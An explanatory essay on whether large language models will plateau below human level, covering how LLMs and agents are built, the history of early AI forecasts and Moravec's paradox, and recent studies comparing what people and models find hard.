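# Will large language models plateau before matching all human skills? The debate and the lesson of early computing

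## What the question means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and most of today's models take in images as well as text. Developers improve them largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) while keeping the same basic method. Some researchers expect LLMs to reach human level in every skill, while others expect a plateau, a lasting stall below human level in at least one skill despite continued investment.

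Both sides of the debate can cite events from the autumn of 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found working with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Household robots are much further behind. A ten-year-old can sort and fold a basket of washing when asked, but no robot system could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote that October in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Companies have begun testing robots on particular chores in customers' homes, including a $30-an-hour cleaning service in San Francisco that CBS News described in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen and take out the trash?*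 (2026), but no machine yet does a child's chores on request in any home. Early AI researchers saw much the same contrast, as programs proved theorems and played checkers decades before any machine could walk across a cluttered room.

### How developers make an LLM

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The network receives a huge body of text split into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The network converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses the example of a professor who gave a student "a lower grade than he…". A good model gives *deserved* and *expected* high probabilities and *grapes* a very low one.

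The training program then compares this guess with the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Back-propagation computes how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the program adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the text itself supplies the correct token, and this is a large part of why developers could scale the method so far. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

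A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on the preferences of human workers who compare several answers to the same request. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, gives the example of r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek took an existing model, gave it many hard problems, and trained it to do more of whatever led to right answers and less of whatever led to wrong ones. Carlini sees little fundamental difference between this and how AlphaZero was trained, a program that became very good at Go by playing against itself.

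Because the reward depends on the result, no person has to demonstrate the solution, and the model can find methods that its teachers never wrote down. However, this training requires an automatic way to check the result. In mathematics and programming, software can compare a final answer, run a test or verify a formal proof. There is no equivalent check for a business plan or a short story.

### Images, movements and agents

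An LLM can process a picture once it has been converted into a sequence. A common method cuts the image into small patches and converts each into a vector of the same length as a word's vector, so the network can process patches and words together. Engineers call these patch vectors tokens too, although they don't come from a fixed vocabulary. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), an online essay, estimates that one frame of high-definition video takes about 2,000 tokens. At 60 frames a second, an hour of video would take 432 million tokens and cost a little over $2,000 at $5 per million.

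A model can also output robot movements much as it outputs words. Engineers may divide the range of each robot joint into, say, 256 steps and assign a token to each step. A gripper that opens to ten centimetres then moves in steps of about 0.4 millimetres. A model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements is called a vision-language-action model. Producing tokens one after another can be too slow for a moving arm, so some designs split the work. In Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, a slower part interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster part turns the result into continuous motor commands 200 times a second.

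By itself, an LLM only extends a sequence of tokens. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop towards a goal. The model outputs an action, such as a web search, a line of code or a button press, and other software carries it out. The result comes back as new tokens, and the loop repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and manages its turns. When an LLM plays the video game *Pokémon Red*, for instance, the harness sends it the screen, relays its button presses to the game and perhaps stores notes on where the player has been.

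Those notes matter because a model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. Anything it learns during a job must fit in its context window, the stretch of tokens it can take in at once, or in records that the harness keeps and feeds back. Two people can therefore watch the same agent succeed and disagree about whether the LLM has the skill. *Current Limitations of LLMs* mostly sets special tools and harnesses aside when it discusses spatial puzzles, in order to judge the model's "raw" intelligence, but a company that wants the work done has no reason to exclude them.

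### Four claims about a plateau

"LLMs will plateau" can mean at least four things, and an observation that refutes one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most technical claim is that pretraining has diminishing returns. Carlini imagines developers spending ten times as much on a model that costs ten times as much to run and is only slightly better. The claim would be doubtful if the next tenfold increase in pretraining improved models as broadly as the previous one did, with all later training held equal. Even if the claim is true, other training methods may continue to improve models. Carlini recalls people saying in 2024 that nothing better than GPT-4 was coming, shortly before reinforcement learning produced a new group of reasoning models.

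Another claim is that text alone cannot teach some skills. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language would "never approximate human intelligence", however long it was trained. According to The Yale Review, which quotes them, the reasoning is that people actively look for information, intervene in the world, live in bodies and care about the consequences of what they do, while an LLM in training passively predicts the next token. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has argued instead that to predict text really well, a network has to acquire a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change. A fair test would need a model that had never received an image or a sensor reading. If it handled unfamiliar physical situations as well as people do, LeCun and Browning would be wrong.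 The dispute matters less in practice than its fame suggests, because a developer who thinks text is not enough can give a model camera input.

A much stronger claim is that the whole method, with every known extension, will stall somewhere below human level. Carlini compares this to trying to reach the moon with taller towers or hot-air balloons. Balloons get closer than towers, but neither will ever arrive. Physical laws explain why balloons fail, but nobody has found such a law for LLMs. Critics instead name abilities that they expect LLMs not to gain. Carlini's candidates include learning a new board game just by reading the rules, producing work clearly better than anything in the training data, reasoning more than a fixed number of steps ahead, and generating new knowledge. Around 2021, Carlini was fairly certain of another limit, that next-token prediction would never yield more than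 a few coherent paragraphs. The advice that follows from this mistake is to commit in advance to one specific limit and to change one's mind if a model passes it. Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic when the essay appeared, still expected some fundamental obstacle but admitted having no idea what it would be.

If LLMs pass a limit that someone predicted, that refutes only that prediction. Refuting the general claim that LLMs will plateau before matching all human skills would require them to match people in every skill under dispute, because one lasting failure is enough to make the claim true. Confirming it is nearly as hard, since a stall of a year or two may end. A halt for lack of money would not confirm it at all. Carlini's analogy for a plateau is the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget rose about fortyfold in seven years and then fell by half in the next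 five. Half a century after the last moon landing, nobody had repeated it. A similar collapse in AI spending could halt LLM progress at any level without showing what further scaling would have achieved.

Finally, capability may keep growing while its use in the economy lags. Some scholars regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to the printing press, whose effects build up over time as institutions adapt. It would count against this view if employers handed whole occupations to a model within months of it mastering the work. People often mistake slow adoption for a stall in capability because the two can look alike. One reader commenting on *Current Limitations of LLMs* knew of no job that an LLM did on its own. Perhaps no model can do a whole job, or perhaps few employers have rearranged one so that a model could. One could find out by giving a model the access and instructions that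 a new employee would get and seeing whether it fails.

### Three senses of sufficiency

Optimists also make claims of different strength. The narrowest is that a language model alone, taking in and producing only text, can gain every mental skill through scaling. LeCun and Browning deny this.

Sufficiency in its usual sense is the broader claim that LLMs, extended by known methods, can reach human level in all the remaining skills. The extensions include cameras, tools, harnesses and robot bodies. It is not obvious where an extended LLM ends and a different invention begins. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes several ways to build the model that controls a robot. Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind start from pretrained vision-language models, so their robots inherit much of what an LLM has learned. The company 1X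 derives movements from a model that generates video, and Generalist AI pretrains on a large record of robots interacting with real objects. If 1X or Generalist AI produced the first robot that could clean any kitchen, it would be a success for pretraining and scaling, but doubtful evidence that LLMs are sufficient.

The least direct claim is that an LLM needs only to become a good enough AI researcher to invent its successor. Carlini compares this to chipmaking, where each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, and nobody in the 1970s could have gone straight to today's processes. In a modest version of the claim, models improve the training data for later models. In a more ambitious version, they devise new architectures and training methods, and the result might not be an LLM. LLMs could therefore permanently plateau in perception or movement and still be sufficient in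 this sense, because a model that can never fold laundry might still design a machine that can.

### The skills in dispute

The disagreement centres on five groups of skills:

- perceiving and understanding the physical world, including spatial relationships and video;
- physical work, from folding a shirt to assembling furniture;
- strategy and planning in unfamiliar situations, whether a new game or a company in trouble;
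- creativity, in the sense of original ideas that do not all converge on the same few themes;
- learning on the job, so that a model gains lasting skill from experience as a new employee does.

All of these depend on reliability and judgment. *Current Limitations of LLMs* names reliability as the biggest obstacle, and also as the one with the clearest improvement. In its example, a model makes a mistake one time in ten and a second pass catches nine out of ten mistakes, which leaves about one error in a hundred for twice the computation. But this works only if the second pass does not share the blind spots of the first, which is hard to achieve when a model checks its own work.

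No single score can settle the question for every group of skills. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks. This pattern is much less regular in LLMs, which can do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on others that look similar. Researchers call this "jagged intelligence".

"Human level" is also hard to define, even for one skill. In the discussion below *Current Limitations of LLMs*, readers argued over whether an LLM should be able to assemble a strong Pokémon team for matches against other players. Most people cannot, and those who can have read strategy guides and practised for many hours, so comparing them with an unpractised model seems unfair to the model. Examinations can be unfair in the other direction because, as The Yale Review points out, those written for people assume that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A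 model's result can therefore look superhuman or childish depending on how much preparation each side was allowed, and that amount is itself in question when the skill is learning on the job.

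## What early AI researchers expected, and what proved hard

### The first programs

The earliest AI programs did work that people associate with cleverness. In 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon completed the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary logic by working backwards. To prove a statement q, it looked for a known result of the form "p implies q", then tried to prove p the same way, until it reached something already proved. The number of possible chains becomes enormous after a few steps, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but can fail, to drop unpromising subproblems. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

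At IBM, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as each side's pieces and kings. The program chose the move that led to the best score, assuming that both players would make their best moves. It also learned by adjusting the weights to narrow the gap between a position's score and the score it got by looking further ahead. By 1959 it played better than Samuel did.

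James Slagle's program at MIT solved integrals much as a student would. It checked a table of standard forms, then tried safe steps such as moving a constant outside the integral, and only then tried a substitution that might not help. For instance, substituting u = x² turns ∫x·exp(x²)dx into ½∫exp(u)du, which is in the table. The program solved 84 of 86 test problems, most of which came from MIT calculus exams.

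Newell (1983) writes in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that by 1965 it was clear that the main AI programs all used the same basic technique, a search guided by heuristics. They also worked in closed domains, with fixed rules and a clear test of success, on problems that a person had already turned into symbols. Samuel's checkers program, for example, received a list of which piece stood on which square, so it never had to recognize the pieces on a board.

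### What the pioneers forecast

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Simon had first presented these predictions in a talk to operations researchers in November 1957. Extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that the two men knew their successes were narrow. They conceded that most of an executive's decisions have vague goals and no known method of solution, but believed that heuristic programs had begun to handle such problems too.

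None of the four predictions came true by 1967. The chess prediction came true in 1997. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) suggested that a 1996 proof by software at Argonne National Laboratory might match the theorem prediction. The proof settled a question about algebras that Herbert Robbins had already posed in the 1930s, so "discover" fits only loosely. Sullivan couldn't name anything that matched the music prediction. Computer models became influential in psychology, but most psychological theories were never written as computer models.

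Simon also made the period's most quoted forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted the essay containing it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Twenty years later no such machine existed, and none does in December 2026. Simon badly misjudged the speed of progress, but he foresaw the order in which machines would acquire skills. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes him as writing that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from duplicating the brain's problem-solving, which he thought might take a decade.

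Some researchers were more cautious. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Some of the most extreme predictions may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that machines would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

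### A summer to see a cup

The most telling miscalculation was about vision. On 7 July 1966 Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, gave the laboratory's summer workers a plan for building "a significant part of a visual system". *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) called for programs that could, in July, pick out balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap and stood against a plain background. In August the group would move on to cigarette packs and batteries, and then to tools and cups. This was far too ambitious, though less so than in popular retellings, where Papert asks students to solve vision in one summer. Three years later, the laboratory's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) covered work on computer vision in detail. Programs that could name everyday objects in ordinary photographs with fair reliability arrived only in 2012.

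It is hard for a computer to find a cup in a picture because the cup's brightness depends on the light falling on it. A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record brightness, say from 0 for black to 255 for white. Each number is roughly the strength of the light on a surface multiplied by the share of that light the surface reflects. Suppose a white cup reflects 80% and the grey table behind it 30%. In window light of strength 250, the cup measures 200 and the table 75. On the side of the cup facing away from the window, the light has a strength of only 75, so that side of the white cup measures 60, which is darker than the grey table.

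A rule that selects bright points therefore misses half the cup, and a rule that detects edges does little better, because brightness changes by 140 across the cup but by only 15 where its shaded side meets the table. One stage of Papert's plan searched for connected regions with "constant" surface properties. In this picture, it could split the cup in two and join the dark half to the table.

Turning the cup causes more trouble because its outline changes. The cup has straight sides from the front and is a circle from above, and its handle disappears when it is at the back. A programmer could store a reference picture for every combination of 100 angles, 20 kinds of lighting and 10 distances, but that would take 20,000 pictures of one cup. Recognizing the cup with a hand around it, or recognizing a different cup, would take even more.

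Some early vision programs succeeded by assuming a simpler world. Lawrence Roberts's 1965 program recognised solid objects with flat faces, and Newell explains that it could infer much of what it could not measure because it assumed the scene held only such objects. That assumption fails for curved objects such as cups. Common sense was also difficult, since researchers discovered that a program needed a surprising amount of knowledge and inference to understand even the simplest short story.

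### Moravec's case for computing power

Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford who was trying to make a robot cart steer by camera, blamed the hardware. His paper *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) estimated how far computers fell short of human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each view as a picture with a million points. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, and he judged the visual part of the brain deep enough to apply about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each picture. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one. Human vision was therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times faster, though Moravec allowed that shortcuts might reduce the gap about tenfold. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons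 in the whole nervous system, put the gap at about a million.

Moravec concluded that this gap had distorted the whole field. He thought researchers were spending years looking for methods that needed little computing power and might not exist, like engineers trying to perfect an aeroplane before they had a decent engine. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that by 1986 a million dollars would buy hardware equal to a human brain.

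John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. As a test, he proposed that if a brute-force method of seeing existed, Moravec should be able to demonstrate it slowly on a single picture. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy's objection was a good one because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply.

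Moravec stuck to his view in *Ripples and Puddles*. He granted that existing hardware might plausibly be sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. His 1988 book *Mind Children* contains the classic statement of what people now call Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement is difficult or impossible. He suggested that this is because perception and movement evolved far earlier than abstract thought.

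Moravec's 1986 date passed with no such machine. In 1988 he predicted about ten trillion operations a second for $1,000 by the 2030s, a forecast that Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls "remarkably accurate". If anything it was cautious, since consumer graphics cards reached that speed for under $1,000 in 2017, at least on calculations that can be done in parallel. His forecasts of what the hardware would do have fared worse. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, thought that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make robots with the senses and movement of a reptile possible. The first widely sold robot vacuum cleaner, the Roomba of 2002, found its way largely by bumping into furniture. Moravec (1998), in *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, expected affordable machines to match the brain's intellectual abilities by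 the 2020s. Slow computers explain part of the delay. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, pointed out that for several decades advanced AI and robotics systems had run on computers that managed only about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect.

### Minsky, Brooks and Dreyfus

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky offered an explanation that did not depend on hardware, arguing that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Slagle could write a program to solve integrals because students can explain each step. But nobody can explain how they recognise a cup, so programmers cannot find the rules by introspection. This explains well why hand-written rules failed, but it gives no reason to expect trouble for a machine that learns from examples.

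Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, concluded in the mid-1980s that robots should do without central reasoning. Earlier robots used their cameras to build an internal map, planned a route on it and then moved, so they failed when the map was wrong. Brooks gave his robots several simple layers of control, each connecting sensors directly to motors. The bottom layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, while a second made it wander and a third drove it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, and no part of the robot held a full picture of its surroundings. Such robots could walk over rough ground like insects and cope with people crossing their path, and the company that Brooks co-founded went on to make the Roomba. But the approach never led to a robot that could cook or tidy a room, so it showed only that some physical skills need very little reasoning.

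From the mid-1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the whole programme of early AI was mistaken, because people act from a sense of their whole situation, which no one can break down into separate facts and rules for a computer. Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that how it feels to be human is no guide to what a computer can do. Newell later admitted that the replies from AI researchers had "simply not engaged" Dreyfus's central objection.

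Dreyfus's record is also mixed. He mocked the chess programs of the day and lost a game to one in 1967, but he was right that written rules would not produce common sense. He was arguing against explicit rules, so it is unclear whether his argument applies to a neural network, whose programmers don't write such rules.

### What Newell called a myth

Some people cite Newell's 1983 chapter as evidence that the paradox was never real, because he called a very similar idea a "myth". He was describing a split between two groups of researchers from 1955 to 1965. AI researchers wrote programs that proved theorems and played games, while specialists in pattern recognition built machines that learned to recognise letters and sounds. The AI researchers considered recognition intellectually shallow. In response, Newell wrote, a myth grew up that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate, while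 abilities people share with animals were very difficult. On this view, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was a mere "add-on".

In that passage, Newell rejected a ranking of the two fields. He offered no evidence there that recognition was easy, and elsewhere in the chapter he described AI's failures at common sense. He could not have been answering Moravec's statement of the paradox, which came five years later. He also warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history.

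Reasoning also proved hard. Newell recalled that the theorem provers of the early 1970s could handle only trivial tasks and that real mathematics seemed as far away as ever. The first programs had managed easy examples of hard skills: exercises from a logic book, a calculus exam, and a respectable game of checkers. Vision researchers had easy examples too, such as bricks on a plain background. The popular story that reasoning was easy for computers and seeing was hard exaggerates the difference, because it compares the best early results in reasoning with the full human skill in seeing.

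### Deep Blue and the 2012 breakthrough

The forecast about chess was the first of the grand ones to come true. *Are Mathematicians In Jeopardy?* (2011), a post on a computer science blog, recounts that IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch on 11 May 1997. Like Samuel's program, Deep Blue looked ahead and scored positions, but it examined about 200 million of them a second on specially built chips. Some of the pioneers had expected that building a machine that mastered chess would reveal the core of human thought. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and it needed a person to move its pieces.

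Computers became much better at recognising objects in 2012, through a different method. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Allowed five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs, including some of coffee mugs, adjusted the network's roughly 60 million parameters until the right labels became likely, so nobody had to tell it what a cup looks like. The team also trained it on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs, so that it would learn to ignore the changes in position and lighting that hand-written rules had failed to handle.

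The basic design dated from the 1980s. The biggest changes since then had been in the supply of labelled photographs and computing power, though some newer training techniques also helped. Text recognition had already gone through smaller versions of the same shift. In an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec described how programs for reading print began in the late 1980s with hand-made detectors for parts of letters, then learned more and more from examples as computers grew faster.

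The result is also relevant to the argument between Moravec and McCarthy. Training the 2012 network took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. At the million operations a second that Moravec assumed for the PDP-10, this would have taken more than ten thousand years. But the finished network needs only one or two billion operations to label a photograph, which a PDP-10 with enough storage could have done in about half an hour at the same speed. So McCarthy was right, at least in this limited sense, that an old computer could run a program that sees, though Moravec was also right that vastly more power was needed, mainly to find the program.

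Vision researchers have since had to relearn this. In recollections reposted on New Savanna (2026), one describes spending months at Oxford designing elaborate networks by hand. In early 2021, a simple system with far more pretraining beat his approach and won him over.

The history supports two readings of whether LLMs will plateau. The methods of 1966 stalled on vision, and more computing power alone would not have fixed them, which is what sceptics expect to happen to LLMs. But a learning method that already existed, a direct ancestor of today's LLMs, later succeeded at vision, the skill that had seemed most resistant, once it had enough data and computing power. That success was limited. The 2012 network gave each photograph a label, which is much less than a toddler can do with a cup. It also depended on pictures that people had already put on the internet for other reasons, and nobody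 had built up a comparable record of what hands feel and do when they fold a shirt.

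## Why tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines

People who accept Moravec's paradox still disagree about its cause. Moravec credited evolution, which has shaped seeing and moving for far longer than it has shaped reasoning. Some critics say the pattern comes mostly from which examples people choose to mention. Others point to training data and feedback, which are plentiful for some skills and scarce for others. These explanations lead to different forecasts about where LLMs might stall.

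### Moravec's evolutionary argument

*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) dates the first neurons to about a billion years ago. For nearly all the time since, animals that saw badly or moved clumsily tended to die before they could breed, so natural selection kept refining the parts of the brain that handle sight and movement. Moravec later estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, too recent for much refinement. A machine therefore has to match an extremely good design to see as well as a person, but only a rough one to reason as well. People assume reasoning is harder because seeing and moving take no conscious effort.

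In 1998 Moravec compared the human retina with computer vision programs and estimated that the whole brain, doing what it evolved to do, performs the equivalent of a hundred trillion computer instructions a second. He estimated that people calculating step by step, as a computer does, manage less than one. That would explain why early computers beat everyone at long multiplication but were very poor at vision. Chess lay in between. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a computer about a thirtieth as powerful as the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measure of Kasparov's efficiency, so the agreement is only weak evidence for his estimates.

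Moravec also devised the explanation after the results were known. In a text archived by Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, he wrote that "in hindsight" reasoning seems much easier than perceiving and acting, a view "not hard to rationalize in evolutionary terms". He never thought the older skills were impossible for machines, though. Octopuses and squid evolved eyes and large brains independently of vertebrates, and in the 1978 essay he took this as a sign that intelligence is easier to build than people sometimes assume.

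### Erdil's version

A skill's evolutionary age alone cannot explain the pattern. Communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, raised this objection in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) and offered a more detailed explanation, which he called speculative.

Erdil began with how little the genome can hold. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each storing two bits of information, for a total of about 750 megabytes. (He gives 400 megabytes, which looks too low, but the argument works with either figure.) The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times what the genome holds. So the genome cannot specify each connection individually, and evolution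 can have supplied only a general layout, a way of learning and some basic instincts. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) draws the same conclusion and treats inborn tendencies as compressed evolutionary knowledge. Such knowledge can still be considerable. Foals, for example, can walk within hours of birth.

If people learn most of what they know after birth, one can estimate how much computation that learning takes. Erdil assumed that each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second and that each firing is worth roughly one arithmetic operation, which gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second for the whole brain. A person lives through about a billion seconds by the age of 30, for a total of 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Even the lower figure is 200,000 times the computation used to train the vision network of 2012. Erdil judged that the leading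 AI systems of 2024 used more computation than a brain, and far more data. Since people still did many things better, he concluded that the brain must have better algorithms for those things.

The claim that people learn from less data than machines is true of text but doubtful for sight and touch. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues note in *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) that language models train on much more language than people receive, but much less data of any other type. A child's advantage at folding a shirt may therefore come as much from years of handling cloth as from a better algorithm.

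Erdil expected the brain's algorithms to be best for skills that are old in evolutionary terms and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but a good communicator gains little among animals that communicate badly, so selection for it was weak until human culture began to grow quickly. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new for evolution to have refined it as much.

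Strong selection also leaves little variation between people. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thought that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand above the average, which makes heavily optimised skills look easy. His rule of thumb follows from this. Given equal training time, the wider the gap between the typical person and the best, the sooner machines should take over the task. He named four kinds of work that he expected machines to take over early, in part or in full:

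- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research;
- software engineering, which also has abundant training data;
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images;
- large parts of senior management, especially those that people can do remotely.

Machines would take longer to replace mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, whose work requires unusual dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists would have less protection, because they work in person but do not need that dexterity.

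The forecasts for mathematics and software have held up very well, though software was a fairly safe choice in December 2024, when models were already improving quickly at it. Other evidence is mixed. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the capabilities of several AI systems and found object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, among the weakest. This fits the evolutionary account, since babies acquire it early. But social cognition was among the strongest, which fits less well because reading other people's intentions is also an old skill with obvious survival value.

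Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's ideas to the American job market. Three AI models scored about 19,000 job tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much the task depends on know-how that people cannot put into words, and how large an advantage the brain's algorithms have. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. Among individual occupations, online merchants and logistics analysts ranked near the top, and riggers and power-line installers near the bottom. These results do not test Erdil's theory, because the models applied criteria taken from it and Schaal did not check whether machines could do the tasks.

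### Which examples people count

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that there is a pattern to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026), he argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright a picture is, because there is nothing left to discover. They also rarely discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because there is no progress to report. The remaining tasks are ones on which people and machines differ, so they will show opposite strengths whether or not tasks in general do.

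The table below shows the effect with invented scores, where 1 is very easy and 10 is very hard.

| Task | For people | For machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a photograph is light or dark | 1 | 2 |
| Add two single-digit numbers | 2 | 1 |
| Play noughts and crosses without losing | 3 | 3 |
| Predict next year's hit songs | 8 | 9 |
| Beat the stock market | 9 | 8 |
| Read an undeciphered ancient script | 10 | 10 |
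| Clear a cluttered table | 1 | 9 |
| Play football in the park | 2 | 10 |
| Fold a basket of laundry | 3 | 8 |
| Find every mention of a name in a million pages | 8 | 3 |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers without paper | 9 | 1 |
| Beat the world chess champion | 10 | 2 |

A correlation of +1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that there is no straight-line trend. Across all twelve tasks the correlation is exactly 0, so knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. Without the first six rows, which nobody finds interesting, the correlation is −0.97.

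This is a good objection to the popular slogan that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and what is easy for people is hard for AI. It is weaker against Moravec, who was comparing particular skills. Laundry is still hard for machines, no matter how many dull tasks are added to the list. The dispute over LLMs also concerns only some of the tasks in the table, those that people can do. To match every human skill, a machine would have to clear away dishes, but it wouldn't have to predict hit songs, since people can't do that either.

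### Studies that measure the correlation

Researchers have begun to directly compare what people and models find difficult. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) tested human volunteers and three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 puzzles of five kinds. The puzzles were simple enough for both people and models to solve reliably, so the study measured difficulty by effort, using the time people took to reach a correct answer and the number of reasoning tokens each model used.

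Among puzzles of the same kind, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations turned negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, because the kinds of puzzle that were hard for people were often not the kinds that were hard for models. Combining four numbers to make 24 took people the most effort and every model the least. Finding the shortest path through a maze took the models the most effort but was easier than average for people.

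The negative figure comes from only five kinds of puzzle, so it depends heavily on which five the researchers chose. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on a different set of six tasks, including vocabulary, arithmetic and stories about what other people believe. They found a positive correlation, meaning that tasks that were harder for the children were generally harder for the models. This pattern was stronger in the more accurate models. The main exception was mental rotation, where the child has to decide which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is a mirror image. All the models performed at about chance on this task.

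Computer work shows a similar mixture. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary software, sorted its tasks by how long a skilled person would need. Agents had difficulty with 76% of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, but also with 44% of those that would take less than half an hour. Some short tasks involved closing a moving pop-up window, which people do without thinking but an agent working from occasional screenshots cannot do reliably. *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's minds, found that models and experts agreed closely on most types of question, yet the models scored below 30% on some that the experts answered unanimously. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that, in most sets of exam-style questions, human difficulty ratings had little or no correlation with model performance.

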